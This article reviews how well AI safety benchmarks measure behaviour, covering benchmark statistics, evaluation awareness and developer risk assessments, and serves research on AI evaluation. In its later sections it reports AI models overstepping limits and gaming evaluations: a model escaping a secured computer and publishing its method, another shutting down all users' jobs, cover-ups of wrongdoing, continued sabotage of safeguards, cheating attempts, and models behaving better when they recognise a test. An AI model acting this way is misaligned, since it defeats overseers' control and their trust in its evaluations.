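- **InjecAgent** and **AgentDojo** test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads.
- **AgentHarm** tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks that take several steps.

They also measured every model's knowledge with MMLU and GPQA Diamond instead of relying on developers' figures. Only five models had AgentDojo results, so the main comparison covers the other three benchmarks and the 18 models with valid scores on all three.

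R-Judge's official score turned out to be a poor measure of safety judgement. It is the F1 score, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" labels that are correct. If a fraction $\pi$ of the records are unsafe, a model that labels everything unsafe gets

$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi}$$

In R-Judge, the share of unsafe records $\pi$ is 0.527, so labelling every record unsafe gives an F1 score of 0.69. Five of 21 models scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Wang and colleagues therefore also used specificity, the share of safe records that a model labels safe. F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity had a correlation of only 0.16. Whether R-Judge results track general capability therefore depends on which score an analyst uses.

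The three benchmarks ranked the models very differently, as these four of the 18 show. Higher is safer in every column.

| Model | Recognises harmless records (R-Judge) | Resists hidden instructions (InjecAgent) | Avoids harmful tasks (AgentHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.24 |

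Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score and the worst R-Judge specificity. It is also one of the weakest models in the comparison. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so the model's good score may partly reflect an inability to complete the tasks.

Across the first seven models, R-Judge specificity and AgentHarm safety correlated at −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between judging fairly and refusing harm. Across all 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. If two scores are unrelated, their rank correlation across seven models has a standard deviation of 0.41, so −0.64 is not very surprising. When Wang and colleagues drew seven of the 18 models at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The larger sample doesn't prove that the two behaviours are unrelated, because leaving out a single developer moved the correlation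 to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on which one was left out.

### Looking for a safety factor

If safe behaviours had a common source, a factor analysis of safety scores should reveal it. Wang and colleagues applied PCA to the models' ranks on the three benchmarks and the two knowledge tests. They retained no components after parallel analysis, which compares components with those from random data. The first component had a variance of 2.04 out of 5, slightly below the threshold of 2.18. But the analysis also failed to detect what MMLU and GPQA surely have in common, so the result mainly shows that 18 models are too few to detect shared factors. Wang and colleagues make no claim about underlying factors.

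*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, while three factors explained 77% and fitted well. The first of the three was how strictly a model refuses. The second came from TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer and was almost uncorrelated with strictness (0.01). The third came from AdvBench and Health-ORSC and had a correlation of 0.65 with strictness. The number of factors is uncertain, because a PCA version of parallel analysis kept only two, but either number is evidence against a single safety factor in these benchmarks.

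*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks by the concept each is supposed to measure. Capability benchmarks with the same label ranked models similarly, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. The paper does not attribute this to poorly built benchmarks, since many safety concepts may have several dimensions.

A single factor can still dominate within one narrow behaviour. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) analysed refusals of harmful prompts in MultiJail, a multilingual benchmark, and found one factor across kinds of harm, meaning that a model that refuses requests about one kind tends to refuse requests about others. This supports a score for refusing harmful prompts, but it is weak evidence about whether the same model would leak documents or resist hidden instructions.

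### Adjusting for knowledge

Wang and colleagues next asked whether the safety scores predict other behaviour once knowledge is taken into account. They ranked the models on a safety score, on the other behaviour and on knowledge, used the knowledge ranks to predict the other two sets, and correlated the errors in those predictions.

The clearest result was an adjusted correlation of +0.72, across 19 models, between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test that wraps 50 harmful requests in three kinds of manipulative prompt. Both tests measure willingness to help with harmful requests, so the result suggests that this willingness carries over from agent tasks to chat. It is not evidence of a broader safety trait, and neither R-Judge specificity nor InjecAgent clearly predicted jailbreak resistance.

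Even this result is imprecise. Resampling the developers gave a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97. Two other models had jailbreak scores but no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90 on AgentHarm, the correlation would be 0.46 and the interval would run from −0.22 to +0.90.

None of the three benchmarks predicted success at ordinary customer-service tasks after the adjustment. But with about 20 models, the study could reliably detect only correlations above roughly 0.6, so weaker ones may well exist.

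Capability had no stable relationship with safe behaviour. Wang and colleagues placed models in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did so in 85% of its decisions and o3-mini in 1%. Among the original models, the more knowledgeable ones behaved worse on average, but this pattern weakened when the researchers added newer models.

| Behaviour | Correlation with knowledge, original 21 models | Correlation with knowledge, enlarged set | 95% interval for the change |
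|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 (40 models) | −0.25 to +0.78 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 (41 models) | −0.14 to +0.69 |

Both intervals for the change include zero, so the relationship may not have changed. For blackmail and leaks, the two correlations are also compatible with zero. Among the 19 added models alone, the correlation was +0.07. It would be premature to claim from these data that more capable models behave worse or better.

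A model's developer seems to matter more to its safety scores than its general knowledge does. o3-mini, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 had similar knowledge scores, but their safety scores in the blackmail and leaking scenarios were 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19. After adjustment for knowledge, differences between developers accounted for about a third of the variation in these scenarios and more than half of the variation in jailbreak resistance. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks ranged from +0.71 for Anthropic to −1.00 for Mistral, though each figure is based on only four to eight models.

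### What is left after subtracting capability

Subtracting what the capability measure predicts from a safety score leaves everything else, including noise, so the adjusted score is not a pure measure of safety. Suppose capability explains 64% of the variance of a safety score, real differences in behaviour explain 20%, and noise makes up the other 16%. After the subtraction, noise makes up 16/36, or 44%, of the remaining variance.

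Some capability remains as well, because every capability measure is imperfect. If two scores $x$ and $y$ correlate at $\rho_{xy}$, and with a capability measure $M$ at $\rho_{xM}$ and $\rho_{yM}$, their correlation after the adjustment is

$$\rho_{xy\cdot M} = \frac{\rho_{xy}-\rho_{xM}\,\rho_{yM}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{xM}^2)(1-\rho_{yM}^2)}}$$

Two "safety" benchmarks that measure only capability plus independent noise can stay correlated after adjusting for capability, if the capability measure is also noisy. If all three measures are equally noisy and correlate with one another at 0.8, the adjusted correlation between the two benchmarks is (0.8 − 0.64)/(1 − 0.64) = 0.44, which an analyst could mistake for a shared safety trait. This problem probably doesn't explain the +0.72 correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance, because jailbreak resistance hardly correlated with knowledge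 before adjustment. But MMLU and GPQA test knowledge and reasoning, not skill at using tools, so the audit's adjusted scores may still reflect some agent skill.

The remainder also mixes behaviours that can conflict. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the strictness factor has HarmBench, which rewards refusing harmful requests, at one end and OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for needless refusals, at the other. A stricter model scores higher on HarmBench but lower on OR-Bench-Hard, so averaging the two hides most of the difference between strict and lenient models. Dropping OR-Bench-Hard makes a model that refuses nearly everything look safest.

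Developers choose how strict to make their products, and two developers with equally good methods may choose differently. The large differences between developers in the audit may reflect such choices, better safety training or both, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

Subtracting the capability trend from a safety score can also hide real safety improvements. An agent that understands what a command will do is less likely to delete someone's files by accident. If that understanding comes with general capability, the adjusted score leaves out its benefit. The adjusted score helps show whether a developer did something for safety beyond making the model more capable, but an evaluator needs the unadjusted rate to find out how often the agent deletes files.

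### When models recognise a test

Averaging many benchmarks removes independent errors but keeps shared ones, and safety tests have a shared error that most capability tests largely escape. If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better than it would in real use. Suppose it misbehaves in a fraction $p$ of the situations it takes to be real, recognises a fraction $w$ of the tests, and never misbehaves in those. Its measured rate of misbehaviour is

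$$(1-w)\,p$$

Two models could both misbehave in 10% of real situations but never in tests they recognise. If the older model recognises a tenth of the tests and the newer one recognises half, their measured rates will be 9% and 5%, so the newer model will look almost twice as safe. Adding a hundred more benchmarks that are equally easy to recognise would shrink the error bars without removing this false difference.

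Models' ability to recognise tests appears to grow with their size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* examined the internal activity of 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters, and found that larger ones distinguished tests from real use more clearly, following a power law. If recognising a test makes models behave better in it, safety scores will rise with capability even when behaviour in real use stays the same. A high correlation between safety scores and capability in Ren and colleagues' test could then be partly due to this recognition.

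A model can distinguish tests from ordinary use internally without acting on the difference. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of any of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, it identified the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that recognition has several forms and that a safety claim can mislead unless it specifies which form the evaluators measured. According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

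The most detailed figures for a single frontier model come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Researchers used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into ordinary language and looked for signs that the model suspected it was being tested, including when its written output did not mention this.

| Setting | Share with signs of test recognition |
|---|---|
| Safety-test transcripts | About 29% |
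| Single turns in safety tests | 7.6%, with another 9.4% unclear |
| Single turns in internal coding work | About 0.3% |

The last figure comes from seven of about 2,700 turns. Coding work is less dramatic than the test scenarios, and Anthropic notes that high-stakes real conversations might trigger more false suspicions. These percentages are also rough, because a second detection method agreed only weakly with the first.

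To estimate how much test recognition affected behaviour, the researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to it in an early version of the model. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly in helping with misuse, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Even then, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 did without any suppression. Recognition made this model's scores look somewhat too good, but it probably doesn't account for the whole improvement over Opus 4.6. The suppression was only partial, though, because stronger suppression would have begun to garble the output.

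The problem persists in later models. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on its predecessor on most alignment measures, but also mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Part of the improvement could therefore come from the model recognising tests. Anthropic also reported that Claude Mythos 5 recognised tests and reasoned about grading at significant rates, without always saying so.

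### One grader for every answer

A flawed grader causes the same kind of error. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test in the audit both used OpenAI models as graders, and OpenAI also made several of the tested models. If the graders were lenient towards one style of refusal, that could have produced some of the +0.72 correlation. Wang and colleagues checked this with graders from other companies. For the jailbreak test, the second grader's scores correlated with the first's at 0.98. For AgentHarm, they substituted a refusal rate judged by a Gemini model, and the correlation fell only from +0.72 to +0.67. These checks make a grader-specific bias unlikely, but they would not reveal a mistake that all the graders share.

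A single scoring rule can greatly affect an evaluation's result even when the grader is unbiased. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to cheat. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

### Why a better-behaved model can be riskier

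Even a perfect measure of average behaviour would not measure risk. Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far on essentially every available measure, but also judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. The company compares it to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but can still put clients in greater danger because people hire experts for harder climbs.

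The comparison amounts to a product of three quantities:

$$\text{expected harm} = n \times p \times h$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks a model does without close supervision, $p$ the chance of misbehaviour per task, and $h$ the average harm when it happens. At best, a safety benchmark estimates only $p$. If a new model halves $p$ but people give it five times as many such tasks, and each failure does four times the damage, expected harm rises tenfold. These figures are invented, but Anthropic gives reasons to expect changes in these directions: more capable models can do more damage, work in ways that are harder for people to follow, and earn enough trust that users watch them less.

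The incidents it describes fit this pattern. In one test, a simulated user told an early version of the model to escape from a secured computer and contact a researcher. The model did both, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. In another case, a researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation job, and it shut down similar jobs belonging to all users. Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with early versions.

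Averages give little warning of very rare events. Monitoring of earlier versions of the model found clear cover-ups of wrongdoing in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. At exactly one in a million, 100,000 test transcripts would have about a 10% chance of containing any cases, while ten million transcripts from real use would contain about ten. Targeted tests can improve these odds by creating situations likely to prompt the behaviour, but only if evaluators think of the right situations. Anthropic tested the first deployable version for 24 hours before wider internal use but did not catch the most concerning behaviour, partly because it is hard to imitate long working sessions on networked computers in automated tests.

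The averages also did not show that the model got worse in one respect. Successful misuse and deception both fell by more than half compared with Claude Opus 4.6. But when outside evaluators started the model partway through a transcript in which it was already sabotaging safeguards, it was more than twice as likely as earlier models to continue the sabotage.

In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from misaligned models as very low, but higher than before. By September it had raised its rating of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.
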